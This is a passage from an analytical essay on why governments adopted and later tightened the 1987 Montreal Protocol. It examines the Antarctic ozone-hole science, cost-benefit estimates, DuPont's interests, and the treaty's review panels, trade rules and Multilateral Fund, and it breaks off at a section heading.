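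But the chlorine explanation had a gap as well. In the reactions that Molina and Rowland described, chlorine monoxide needs a free oxygen atom to release its chlorine. The spring sun is so low over Antarctica that the lower stratosphere has almost no free oxygen atoms. Douglass and colleagues describe the mechanism that scientists eventually accepted:

1. In winter a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, which cools below −80°C, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere.
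2. Most of the chlorine is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. On the cloud particles these compounds react and release chlorine gas.
3. When the sun returns, visible light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and each atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone to form chlorine monoxide.
4. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together. Weak sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine to attack more ozone, without any free oxygen atoms.

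From late August, these reactions and a related one involving bromine destroy 1–2% of the ozone per day. By early October, almost none is left at altitudes between about 16 and 20 km.

American agencies organised expeditions to Antarctica to decide between the explanations. Scientists on the first, in 1986, thought the cause was probably chemical. On 30 July 1987, seven weeks before the signing, a team from the State University of New York wrote in Nature that its observations left “little doubt” that chlorine chemistry was directly involved. A second ground expedition and a series of research flights followed that August and September. According to RealClimate, the flights provided the definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation, but the scientists did not announce their results until 30 September, two weeks after delegates had signed the Protocol.

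The cause of the ozone hole was therefore less uncertain in September 1987 than Benedick and Albritton imply. Scientists had not reached a consensus, but delegates who followed the journals could have known that the evidence increasingly pointed to CFCs.

### Testing the view by dates

| Date | Antarctic science | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | | UNEP adopts a plan of action on the ozone layer |
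| March 1985 | | Vienna conference asks for a protocol by 1987 |
| May 1985 | British team reports the loss at Halley Bay | |
| November 1985 | New York Times prints the satellite map | |
| 1986 | First expedition considers a chemical cause probable | |
| November 1986 | | United States authorises its negotiators to seek deep cuts |
| 30 July 1987 | New York team reports “little doubt” about chlorine | |
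| 16 September 1987 | | Governments adopt the Protocol |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce the results of the 1987 expeditions | |

The hole cannot explain why governments began negotiating. The Toronto Group had sought international controls since 1984, and the Vienna conference set the 1987 target two months before anyone outside a few research groups knew about the Antarctic loss. Popular accounts are sometimes unclear about this sequence. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, names the discovery of the hole, along with the 1974 hypothesis, as a catalyst for international action, but gives UNEP's 1977 plan as the first step.

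The dates do allow a narrower claim, that the hole made the treaty stricter than it would otherwise have been. But the prediction had grown stronger between the two conferences, which could also explain the stricter terms.

Bhartia and McPeters, who helped discover the hole and might have been tempted to overstate its influence, write that it “arguably” did not directly influence the signing. They think its larger effect was to persuade the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out of CFCs. That would place its main effect after the signing in September 1987, when scientists could also explain what had caused the hole.

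People who think the hole was important can reply that ministers had to judge whether further delay was safe, and that an unexplained collapse of ozone made delay look more dangerous. Reagan's diary suggests that the scientific distinctions may have mattered little to political leaders. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) records that on 18 June 1987, three months before the Antarctic results, he wrote of fluorocarbons “that are destroying the Ozone layer”. He treated this cause as settled while his government's scientists were still investigating it. But he did not mention Antarctica, and he could have been thinking of the predicted global loss of ozone.

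Uncertainty about the hole's cause could also have worked against controls. If delegates had based the treaty on the hole and the expeditions had then found a natural cause, opponents could have used that to discredit the whole case against CFCs. American negotiators had this risk in mind when they insisted on keeping Antarctica out of the formal talks. Their caution implies they thought the case for controls could be made without the hole.

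### Instructions and press coverage

Dated instructions to negotiators would be better evidence of the ozone hole's influence than later recollections. If the hole changed a government's position, the government's instructions should have become stricter after the news spread, and officials should have mentioned Antarctica when they explained the change.

The American negotiating instructions became stricter, but the reasons officials gave do not clearly show that the hole was the cause. The key document is the request for authority to negotiate, which the State Department approved in November 1986. It is attached to a briefing paper by Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. In it, officials proposed a freeze followed by cuts that would leave only uses without a commercial substitute. The section on the problem cites the long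 lifetime of the chemicals and threats to both “the quantity and the vertical distribution of ozone”, but does not mention Antarctica. The concern with vertical distribution came from the models.

George Shultz, the Secretary of State, also didn't mention the ozone hole when he wrote a letter in June 1987 defending the American position against other departments. He cited a growing international consensus on the threat, which he credited largely to research by NASA and NOAA. That research could include the satellite maps, but Shultz doesn't say so.

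These papers are a limited test of this view, because the United States had wanted controls before the hole was known. Evidence from governments that changed sides would be a better test. Benedick's briefing includes some. He wrote that West Germany and Japan had told American officials they were led to rethink their positions by high-level American approaches. Benedick was arguing that Washington should not weaken its stance, so he had reason to stress its influence on other countries. But he wrote three months before the signing, so hindsight about the treaty could not have shaped his account. Historians can check much of the American side in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1989, Volume XLI*, which covers the negotiations for both treaties, but the instructions that the EC's members and Japan gave their negotiators would be more revealing.

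Press coverage gives some support to the view that the hole produced the agreement by influencing public opinion. Grundmann found that the number of articles about ozone in leading American newspapers rose rapidly in 1986 and 1987. Television showed NASA's colour animations when most large newspapers still printed in black and white. Nova broadcast a documentary about the hole in February 1987, Swiss and French programmes covered it that spring, and British viewers saw the Nova film on 3 September, less than two weeks before the signing.

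But coverage was modest compared with that of Chernobyl or the Challenger disaster, and newspapers wrote more about the politics of ozone than about the science. Some of the increase must therefore have been reporting on the negotiations themselves. Coverage was heaviest in the United States, whose government already favoured controls. Good evidence that the hole changed policy would be a rise in attention in a country reluctant to accept controls, followed by a change in its instructions to its negotiators.

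The hole could also have influenced American policy through Congress without appearing in the instructions. Shultz's letter mentions "intense Congressional and media interest", and a few days later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a prompt cut of at least 50%. American officials had a more practical reason to care about that pressure, because a court-approved settlement with an environmental group required EPA to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further at home. In the November 1986 request, State Department officials called it an "important goal" to reach an international agreement before American firms faced controls that their foreign competitors did not.

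## The view that control paid for the states and firms that led it

The American concern about foreign competitors suggests that the countries that led the negotiations may have expected to gain from cutting CFCs, a simpler motive than fear for the ozone layer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the US government saw such large health benefits at such low cost that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. He draws heavily on the economist Scott Barrett and takes his American figures from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on the danger that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

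### Why ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that cutting a pollutant costs a country 3, and that each cut benefits both countries by 2. If both cut, each gains 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. But a country that cuts alone gains 2 and pays 3, while its neighbour gains 2 without paying. So neither cuts, and neither gains anything. Many shared-resource problems resemble this game, according to Barrett (1999), and the best outcome for the group may not last when each government decides for itself.

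Sunstein says the ozone problem had a different structure, and he supports this with estimates first published in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The money figures below are for the United States only, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Full treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0 | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 0 | 1,352 | 3,554 |
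| World ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| World ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that cuts alone ends up worse off than if nobody had cut, but on these figures the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by cutting alone. Other countries' cuts were worth a further $2,202 billion to Americans at no extra cost, so the United States also had good reason to want a treaty.

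The table omits the case in which other countries cut CFCs and the United States does not. If that case had paid better still, Washington would have had a reason to leave the cuts to others. But EPA also estimated the effect of the United States going beyond the treaty and cutting CFCs by 80% while every other country complied. The extra American cut would have brought $14 billion in benefits for $3 billion in costs. If exceeding the treaty's requirements paid even when everyone else was complying, it is hard to see how making no cuts could have paid better.

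If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed ozone loss. By 2100, growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if it had done nothing. The benefits would still have exceeded a trillion dollars, because many Americans would have lived out their lives before the worst of the loss.

### Where the figures came from

EPA reached its estimate of the benefits in five steps.

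1. It projected that the use of CFCs and halons would grow roughly in line with income per head until 2050 and then level off.
2. It put those emissions through a simplified model of the atmosphere, which showed ozone falling by half or more by the end of the 21st century.
3. It worked out how much extra ultraviolet light would reach the ground and how many cancers would follow. Among Americans born before 2075, it expected about 178 million extra cases of the commoner skin cancers, 890,000 extra melanomas and 3.7 million extra deaths.
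4. It valued each death avoided at $3 million. For cancers that people survived, it counted the cost of treatment but not the suffering.
5. It discounted future benefits by 2% a year, because economists usually count a benefit for less the later it comes.

Nearly all the estimated benefit comes from avoiding skin cancer, which was worth about $3.5 trillion under the strictest controls that EPA considered. Avoiding cataracts added only about $3 billion, and protecting crops from ultraviolet light less than $28 billion. Sunstein attributes the totals to preventing more than five million cancer deaths by 2165, but that number includes people born after 2075, whom EPA left out of this comparison. The correct number for his table is 3.7 million.

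The discount rate matters a great deal over such a long period. At 2%, a life valued at $3 million and saved 75 years from now is worth about $680,000 today. At 6%, it is worth about $38,000. EPA tried the higher rate and found that the value of the deaths avoided still exceeded the costs by about 12 to 1.

The time horizon matters just as much. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study that stops at 2060. In this estimate, the treaty prevents about 333,500 skin-cancer deaths, less than a tenth of the number EPA expected it to prevent among Americans alone. The benefits are $1,131 billion and the costs $235 billion, a ratio of about 5 to 1, compared with 170 to 1 in EPA's estimate for the United States. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from deaths after 2060, which depend on the least certain part of the forecast.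 EPA expected a 15.7% loss of ozone by 2050, whereas the scientists advising the negotiators had spoken of about 10% within 75 years, even if emissions grew by 3% a year.

Critics have attacked EPA's ozone estimates as inflated. *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from CEI, a group that campaigns against regulation, objects that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in UV-B or clearly linked ozone loss to rising skin cancer. It criticizes later estimates of $8 trillion to $32 trillion, but EPA's 1988 figures also relied on predicted rises in UV-B. Even if the 1988 figures overstated the treaty's benefits a hundredfold, the benefits would still have exceeded EPA's estimate of the costs.

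The date of EPA's analysis is a more awkward problem for Sunstein. EPA finished it in August 1988, more than ten months after the signing, and included the case of the United States acting alone “for comparison purposes only”. His table therefore cannot show what American officials believed when they chose their position.

On 15 May 1987, Thomas Moore of the President's Council of Economic Advisers proposed a paragraph on costs and benefits for a paper going to the cabinet. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. He valued this benefit at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. He estimated that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, a benefit he valued at $106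 billion.

Moore called his estimate a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all benefits other than health. It also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, which opponents of controls in Washington would soon dispute. Fifteen months later EPA valued the same freeze and 20% cut at $3,396 billion, about two and a half times as much. The two estimates differed widely, but both put the benefits far above the costs. The National Security Archive credits the Council with swaying the cabinet, although historians can still argue about how much its calculations influenced the decision.

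### What the payoffs leave unexplained

On EPA's figures, a worldwide freeze on CFCs would have given the United States $3,307 billion in net benefits, 93% of what it got from the whole treaty. Adding a 20% cut, as the EC had offered in April 1987, raised this to 95%. The rest of the treaty brought about $179 billion in benefits for $9 billion in costs. But if the American government had cared only about these totals, it could have accepted the EC's offer and kept nearly all the net benefits. The payoff argument is therefore much weaker as an explanation of why American negotiators held out for deep cuts than of why the United States wanted a treaty at all.

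This view is also hard to square with what the United States did before 1987. Sunstein says the country had “essentially complied” with the Protocol in advance. That is hard to accept, because the treaty measured cuts from 1986, eight years after the ban on CFC sprays, so the earlier reductions did not count. If further cuts would have paid even without action by other countries, the government had passed them up for years. When it began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its spray ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

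Sunstein asks why a treaty was necessary if cutting CFCs was in each country's interest, and he gives several answers. Some governments had less to gain than the United States and would cut only if others did. Developing countries wanted financial help, and those with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer. Governments also learned from the talks about risks and substitutes that they might otherwise have ignored. These answers are sensible, but they limit the argument from self-interest. Many countries did not see cutting CFCs unilaterally as obviously worthwhile, so American self-interest cannot explain why they signed.

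### Evidence from other countries

Economists have tested whether other governments acted as the payoff argument predicts. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), examined the emissions cuts that 61 countries made in the late 1980s. They found the pattern consistent with each government choosing its own cuts without a binding agreement. Sunstein relies on their finding that many countries cut emissions earlier and further than the Protocol required.

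However, early cuts may not be voluntary. A government that has signed a treaty, or expects to, may start early to give firms time to adjust, and Sunstein concedes in a footnote that the treaty may have prompted some of the reductions. By the end of the 1980s, scientists had also tied CFCs to the ozone hole, which gave governments stronger reasons to act than they had in September 1987.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, a working paper on the Protocol, reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses data from the years when each country managed its own CFCs to estimate how production rose with income. It then compares the path emissions might have followed without cooperation with the path the Protocol set. The two differ, so on this evidence the treaty did more than record what governments would have done anyway. This is a better test than counting early cuts because it tries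 to estimate what would have happened without a treaty. But it assumes that countries would have behaved as before even as the scientific evidence became more alarming.

In *An Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta sought to explain governments' differing positions by how vulnerable each country was to the damage and how much it would cost to reduce pollution. They expected vulnerable countries with low costs to push for strict rules, and less vulnerable countries with high costs to resist them. Countries with low vulnerability and low costs would do neither, while vulnerable countries with high costs would have reasons to do both. The scheme broadly matched the positions governments had taken on ozone and on acid rain in Europe.

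Richer countries seem to have divided over ozone more because of costs than because of vulnerability. The models predicted larger ozone losses at higher latitudes, and Britain lies further north than almost all of the United States. Most of its people also have light skin. If vulnerability had been decisive, Britain should have been at least as keen on controls as the United States. But it had more to lose from them, because it earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs and, unlike the United States, had not already stopped using them in most sprays.

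### DuPont and the substitutes

Firms' interests could also have turned a government for or against controls. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, resisted strict controls for a decade. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the chlorine hypothesis was "purely speculative". The company looked for substitutes anyway, as the public turned against spray cans and regulators began to act. It stopped the search around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986.

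That year DuPont also endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, while maintaining that CFCs posed no imminent hazard. It said that substitutes could be ready within about five years if market conditions were right, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless a limit made CFCs scarcer and more expensive.

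A purely American limit would have been much less attractive, because DuPont would have had to charge its customers more while European producers went on selling cheap CFCs to the rest of the world. The company warned that production would move to countries that had not signed unless as many countries as possible took part in any phase-out. Sunstein lists further motives: CFCs were not very profitable, DuPont cared about its reputation, and American firms probably expected to be better than foreign ones at making substitutes. The EC suspected that the American firms had already developed some in secret.

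Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell extended the point about profit in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994). Regulation usually imposes costs on a few producers and spreads small benefits over the public, so the producers have good reason to fight it. But sometimes it limits the supply of a product or makes customers switch to a more expensive one, and then the producers can profit at consumers' expense. Oye and Maxwell counted CFCs among these cases.

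EPA's analysis shows how the first kind of profit could arise. If the agency limited supply by giving quotas to existing producers, the price of CFCs would rise and the producers would keep the difference. EPA estimated that American buyers would pay them an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. It did not count this as a cost to society, since the money would only pass from buyers to producers. But it warned that producers might delay substitutes to prolong the shortage. If industries were also slow to conserve CFCs, a two-year delay could raise these payments by more than $10 billion.

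So producers could profit from controls in two ways. A firm that hoped to sell substitutes would want CFCs to disappear quickly, while one that hoped to profit from scarce CFCs would want a limit loose enough to keep that business going.

DuPont's statements after the treaty fit the second position better. In 1987 its representatives told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis and that the science was not yet conclusive. In early 1988, months after governments had agreed to halve CFC consumption, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to the Senate that the evidence “does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions”. A company with cheap substitutes ready to sell would have had little reason to write that letter. DuPont decided soon afterwards to stop making CFCs, but only once scientists had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

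None of this proves that DuPont was calculating its profits from quotas, and EPA published its figures two years after the company changed its position. The simpler reading is that DuPont had come to expect some regulation and preferred a moderate rule that also bound its competitors. That preference would still have helped the American government, which could negotiate without its largest producer opposing any treaty. But it would not explain why the government asked for cuts of up to 95%, far more than DuPont thought the evidence justified.

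### Can interest be separated from prediction?

Moore's paragraph begins “Given the current model projections of ozone depletion”. Without those projections, his calculation would have contained only costs. So would EPA's, because nobody had yet counted any extra cancers from ozone loss and every death in its tables was a forecast. The claim that the United States acted from self-interest therefore assumes that it believed the prediction.

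Sunstein's own history shows how closely the two were connected. In 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Five years later the government was demanding deep cuts. The reversal came partly from a change in the administration's attitude to regulation and partly from new evidence about how much ozone the country stood to lose.

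Stephen DeCanio, a senior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, agrees that economic arguments did much to persuade the Reagan administration to lead, but adds that the calculation involved moral choices. In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), he writes that officials recognised they had to decide how to value a risk to life and how much weight to give future generations. Once they adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

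This qualification is serious because most of the benefits would go to people not yet born. A government that cared only about living voters would have counted a far smaller benefit. Sunstein accepts that the low discount rate suggests some altruism, but points out that it extended only to future Americans. DeCanio's point is also limited, because the benefits still exceeded the costs at 6%, a rate that gives distant generations very little weight. The case for some regulation therefore did not depend on giving all generations equal weight.

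Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked for the American government from 1992 to 2001, doubts that states decide by comparing costs and benefits. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, he describes American positions as the outcome of bargaining between agencies with different duties and values, and he thinks politicians are “too savvy” to rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. Most of his objections concern climate change, where he considers the uncertainties far greater. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, another reply to Sunstein, the economists Orszag and Dinan accept that perceived domestic costs and benefits strongly affect whether a country joins a treaty, but warn that average estimates hide the possibility of catastrophe.

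That warning applies to ozone as well. The models behind the American figures had not predicted the Antarctic hole, and EPA left the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel out of its 1988 analysis because they had come too late. An official who feared another such surprise had a reason to support controls, and the figures did not count it. Sunstein thinks much of the ministers' support came from an informal sense that the danger was grave and the remedy cheap, and he does not insist that they followed a formal calculation. That account is easier to believe than one based on formal calculation, but it is harder to test.

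The argument about costs depends much less on the prediction. Countries that had all seen the same forecasts differed in what a substitute would cost them, how much they earned from CFC exports and whether they had already given up CFC sprays. The modellers at Würzburg had largely agreed by April 1987, yet the United States and the EC still wanted very different treaties. These interests can therefore help explain why governments disagreed about how far to go, even though the prediction gave them a reason to act.

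In May 1987 nobody knew the costs well either. Moore expected much better estimates once firms had experience with substitutes, and he noted that the further 30% cut would come only after another scientific, technical and economic review.

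## The view that the treaty succeeded because it could be revised

The review that Moore mentioned was one of several arrangements for changing the treaty. Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, thinks these arrangements mattered more than the limits delegates agreed in 1987. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that countries cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in fifteen years, whereas the original schedule only required them to halve CFCs. He attributes the 95% cut to the rapid tightening of the controls and the innovations that followed. In an earlier chapter, *The Montreal Protocol: The First Adaptive Global Environmental Regime?* (1998), Parson says members of an adaptive regime accept from the start that they can't fully know what their goal will require, and adjust their measures as they learn.

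The option to revise the treaty explains its success better than it explains why governments signed it. But a government that doubts the science can more easily accept a modest limit if it expects a later review. Moore's paper and the EC's insistence on a review before deeper cuts show that officials had thought about this in 1987, but not that any government would have refused to sign a treaty that could not be revised.

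### How the parties could change the limits

UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* sets the timetable for the four-yearly reviews, and Article 2 of the Protocol contains the rules for tightening a limit. The process has five steps.

1. At least a year before each review, the parties convene panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics.
2. The panels report their conclusions within a year.
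3. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposal for tighter limits to all parties at least six months before they meet.
4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption.
5. The decision binds every party, usually six months after the official notice, as the treaty text quoted in University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* provides.

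The parties can vote to change the limits on chemicals they already control. Such a decision is called an adjustment, and it binds even a country that voted against it. This is unusual, because a government normally has to ratify a new treaty obligation before it applies. Adding a chemical or changing the treaty's other rules requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties used both methods when they met in London in June 1990. Their adjustment tightened the limits on CFCs and halons and took effect for all parties in March 1991. Their amendment added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. It did not enter into force until August 1992, and by the end of July 1993 only 65 parties had ratified it.

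The London amendment also changed the voting rule. Under the old rule, the largest consumers could together block an adjustment, however many other countries supported it. The new text, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required the two-thirds majority to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Developing countries could now block an adjustment as a group, which made it safer for them to join a treaty whose limits might tighten.

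### Why firms helped the experts

To recommend tighter limits, the panels had to know how far industry could cut its use of CFCs, and earlier attempts to find out had gone badly. Parson describes two American studies from 1979. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50%. Both had surveyed and interviewed firms, which had little reason to help regulators restrict the firms' products. Supporters of controls did not know enough about the technology to prove the firms wrong.

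UNEP started the Protocol's panels in 1988, and the parties approved them the following year, according to *Assessment Panels*, a UNEP account of their history. The organisers of the technology panel recruited mostly from companies that used CFCs. They set up separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and sprays, and each judged whether particular substitutes would work in particular uses.

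Companies had a reason to lend their best engineers this time. They faced a 50% cut, and in the United States they had already given up CFC sprays, the one large use that was easy to replace. The groups had more expertise than even the largest firm, and their work together was protected from antitrust law. Members also learned early which substitutes were likely to sell.

Industry experts might still have slanted the advice. To limit this, the organisers chose people who understood each other's work but had different interests. Companies that made substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the companies that would have to buy them worried about the cost of moving too fast. Each side could recognise the other's weak claims. The organisers at first excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction, and admitted them only in 1990.

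In his oral history for ADST, the American trade official Robert Reinstein recalls a closer relationship, in which industry had an “equal role”, but he does not mention the early exclusion of producers. During the 1990 talks, someone suggested controlling every form of trichloroethane, the chemical group that includes methyl chloroform. Reinstein turned to the industry representatives sitting behind him. They had a stake in the result, but they could tell him immediately that the other form did not affect the ozone layer and had quite different uses.

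According to Parson, the technology panel often found that users could cut further and faster than anyone had believed, and its judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. He also points out that assessing technology, unlike measuring the ozone layer, can change the thing being assessed, because engineers who meet to ask whether a solvent can be replaced may find the replacement. The panel therefore helped to bring about some of the progress it reported.

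The method did not always work. When firms thought they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously, and the reports were weak. Participants also held back information when a verdict could decide whether a particular company's product succeeded or failed.

### Trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund

Tighter limits would have achieved little if production had moved to countries outside the treaty. At Montreal, Reinstein argued for restrictions on three kinds of trade with those countries. Delegates agreed to ban trade in the chemicals themselves. The parties would later draw up a list of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Delegates agreed only to study whether it was feasible to restrict trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, mainly electronics.

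Reinstein explains the purpose with the example of a small refrigerator. The substitutes cost more than CFCs and worked slightly less well, so the walls had to be thicker. A manufacturer in a country outside the treaty could have kept using CFCs and undercut American firms in their own market. He particularly wanted South Korea, which was industrialising fast and had not come to Montreal, to see that it would gain nothing by staying out. To comply with world trade rules, delegates exempted any country that could show it was taking equivalent measures, which only Colombia did.

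Reinstein says the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because everyone joined in the end. That could mean the threat worked, or that countries had other reasons to join. China is the best evidence that the threat worked. In the interview *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), the legal scholar Charles Sabel says Chinese officials were divided over joining because the country had recently invested in factories to make the banned chemicals. He says the decisive argument for joining was that China could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries.

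But China joined in 1991, after the parties had also offered money. At their 1990 London meeting, they created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined. Sabel and David Victor, a professor of public policy, write in Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* that the fund paid essentially all of the developing countries' compliance costs, including new equipment and the officials needed to plan and supervise the phase-out. Whenever the parties tightened the limits, they also had to revise the funding. The International Science Council reports that all 142 developing countries had stopped using CFCs and halons by 2010.

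### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March 1988, six months after the signing. After rechecking the ground records and allowing for natural influences such as the solar cycle, the panel found that column ozone between 30° and 64° N had fallen by 1.7 to 3% from 1969 to 1986, and by 2.3 to 6.2% in winter. It also concluded that the satellite's instrument had deteriorated and exaggerated the decline, so the delegates at Montreal who distrusted it had been right.

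The panel said the evidence strongly indicated that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. It was less confident about the cause of the northern losses, which it said CFCs and other trace gases might explain “wholly or in part”.

On 24 March, nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although earlier that month its chairman had written to the Senate opposing dramatic cuts. Neither the prediction nor the treaty had led the company to give up CFCs, so the panel's findings are the most likely reason for the change. The treaty probably made the decision easier, because DuPont was already due to lose much of its market.

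Governments followed within a year. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, cites press reports that the head of the EPA called for a total ban in September 1988 and that the EC's twelve members agreed on one the following March. The parties then added a phase-out to the treaty at London and moved it to an earlier date at Copenhagen in November 1992. The limits below are for industrial countries.

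| Decision | Limits on CFCs | Evidence of ozone loss | Evidence on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 | Global loss predicted; ozone hole observed, but scientists disagreed about the cause | Experts expected to replace about half of the products |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, phase-out by 2000 | Hole attributed to CFCs; loss measured over northern mid-latitudes | Technology panel thought a cut of over 95% was possible by 2000 |
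| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, phase-out by 1996 | Northern losses found in spring and summer as well as winter | Experts thought an earlier phase-out was feasible |

The revisions greatly reduced the amount of CFCs that countries could use. Over the twenty years from July 1989, the original 1987 schedule would have allowed a country that consumed 100 units in 1986 about 1,350 units. The London schedule allowed about 700 and the Copenhagen schedule about 500, apart from exemptions. The gap would have kept widening, since the 1987 limits had no end date and would have allowed another 50 units every year.

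Benedick's claim that governments acted on a prediction therefore fits only the modest cut of 1987, in the first row of the table. Governments agreed to end production only after scientists had measured the northern ozone loss and traced the Antarctic loss to CFCs. In March 1988, however, scientists had only tentatively attributed the northern loss to CFCs, so even then governments did not wait for complete proof.

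The table cannot show how much of the tightening was due to the new evidence on ozone, because the evidence on substitutes improved at the same time. By 1990, ministers had more reason to fear CFCs than in 1987 and also knew that CFCs would be easier to give up.

The treaty's provisions for revision explain how governments could respond within three years, without negotiating a new treaty, once the evidence had worsened. They do not explain why the parties made the limits stricter, since the parties could have used the same reviews to relax the controls if the ozone losses had turned out to be natural.

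They also allowed governments to correct their own remedy. Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still destroy ozone, though much less of it. At Copenhagen, the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs too. Reinstein, who led the American delegation, says the phase-out was gradual so that owners could keep servicing existing equipment.

### Which experts mattered?

Haas credits atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials rather than Parson's engineers. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and a belief about what should be done. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, as well as UNEP and State Department files, he concludes that they shaped the timing and strictness of the controls. They persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Above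 all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, and other governments and firms had to respond once those two acted.

A diagram of Haas's network, UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Benedick and his superior, John Negroponte, alongside Rowland, Molina, Watson and Farman. Contact among people like these helps explain how a finding could reach a negotiator quickly. But many of them later wrote the history of the treaty or gave interviews about it, and they had reason to think they had mattered. One scientist, affiliated with an environmental or other private organisation, described opponents of controls to Haas as “Martians”. DuPont also fits Haas's account poorly, because even if the network influenced the company, it took measured ozone losses in the north to make it give up CFCs.

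Sabel and Victor think the participants knew much less at the start. In their account, the Protocol began with a “thin consensus”. Governments agreed that ozone loss had to stop and that a 50% cut was a reasonable first step, but they did not agree on the size of the risk, when substitutes would be ready, or whether 50% was the right figure. The participants learned the rest by experiment. Firms tried alternatives, committees for each sector compared the results, and the parties turned the successful alternatives into general requirements.

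Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to carry the drug into the lungs, show how this worked. The relevant committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country about what patients needed. CFC inhalers stayed exempt while firms developed and tested other propellants. Once several firms had succeeded, the committee warned the industry that CFC inhalers would be banned. Sabel and Victor emphasise exemptions and extended deadlines like these because, from a distance, the parties seem only to have tightened the rules.

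Haas therefore disagrees with Sabel and Victor about how much the scientists agreed. Sabel complains that people wrongly attribute the treaty's success to mature science, and he is right that key reactions in the Antarctic were poorly understood. But he and Victor overstate the disagreement about risk. The modellers at Würzburg had produced similar forecasts in April 1987, and Haas's network could rely on those forecasts even while its members argued about the ozone hole.

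Parson agrees with Sabel and Victor that people in industry had much of the necessary knowledge, but they differ over what made those people share it. Parson stresses the binding 50% cut. Sabel and Victor describe a "penalty default", a threatened outcome so unattractive that firms prefer to help the regulator find a better one. The threats they mention are mostly vaguer than a legal limit: angry voters, damage to a company's brand and exclusion from markets. They say DuPont broke with the rest of the industry to demand a phase-out because it feared for its reputation. That may be true of March 1988, but in 1987 the company was still arguing against drastic cuts, so fear for its reputation had not been enough on its own.

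The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni doubts that Montreal can support such a general theory. In *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, she finds it concerning that Sabel and Victor use Montreal as their main example, and asks why its lessons have not helped climate policy in three decades. Sabel and Victor answer that climate negotiators copied the wrong parts: they took the global targets and left out the committees for each sector. But their other two main examples are Californian car standards and a European water law, so of the three, only Montreal shows the method working worldwide.

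### Did the first limits start the search for substitutes?

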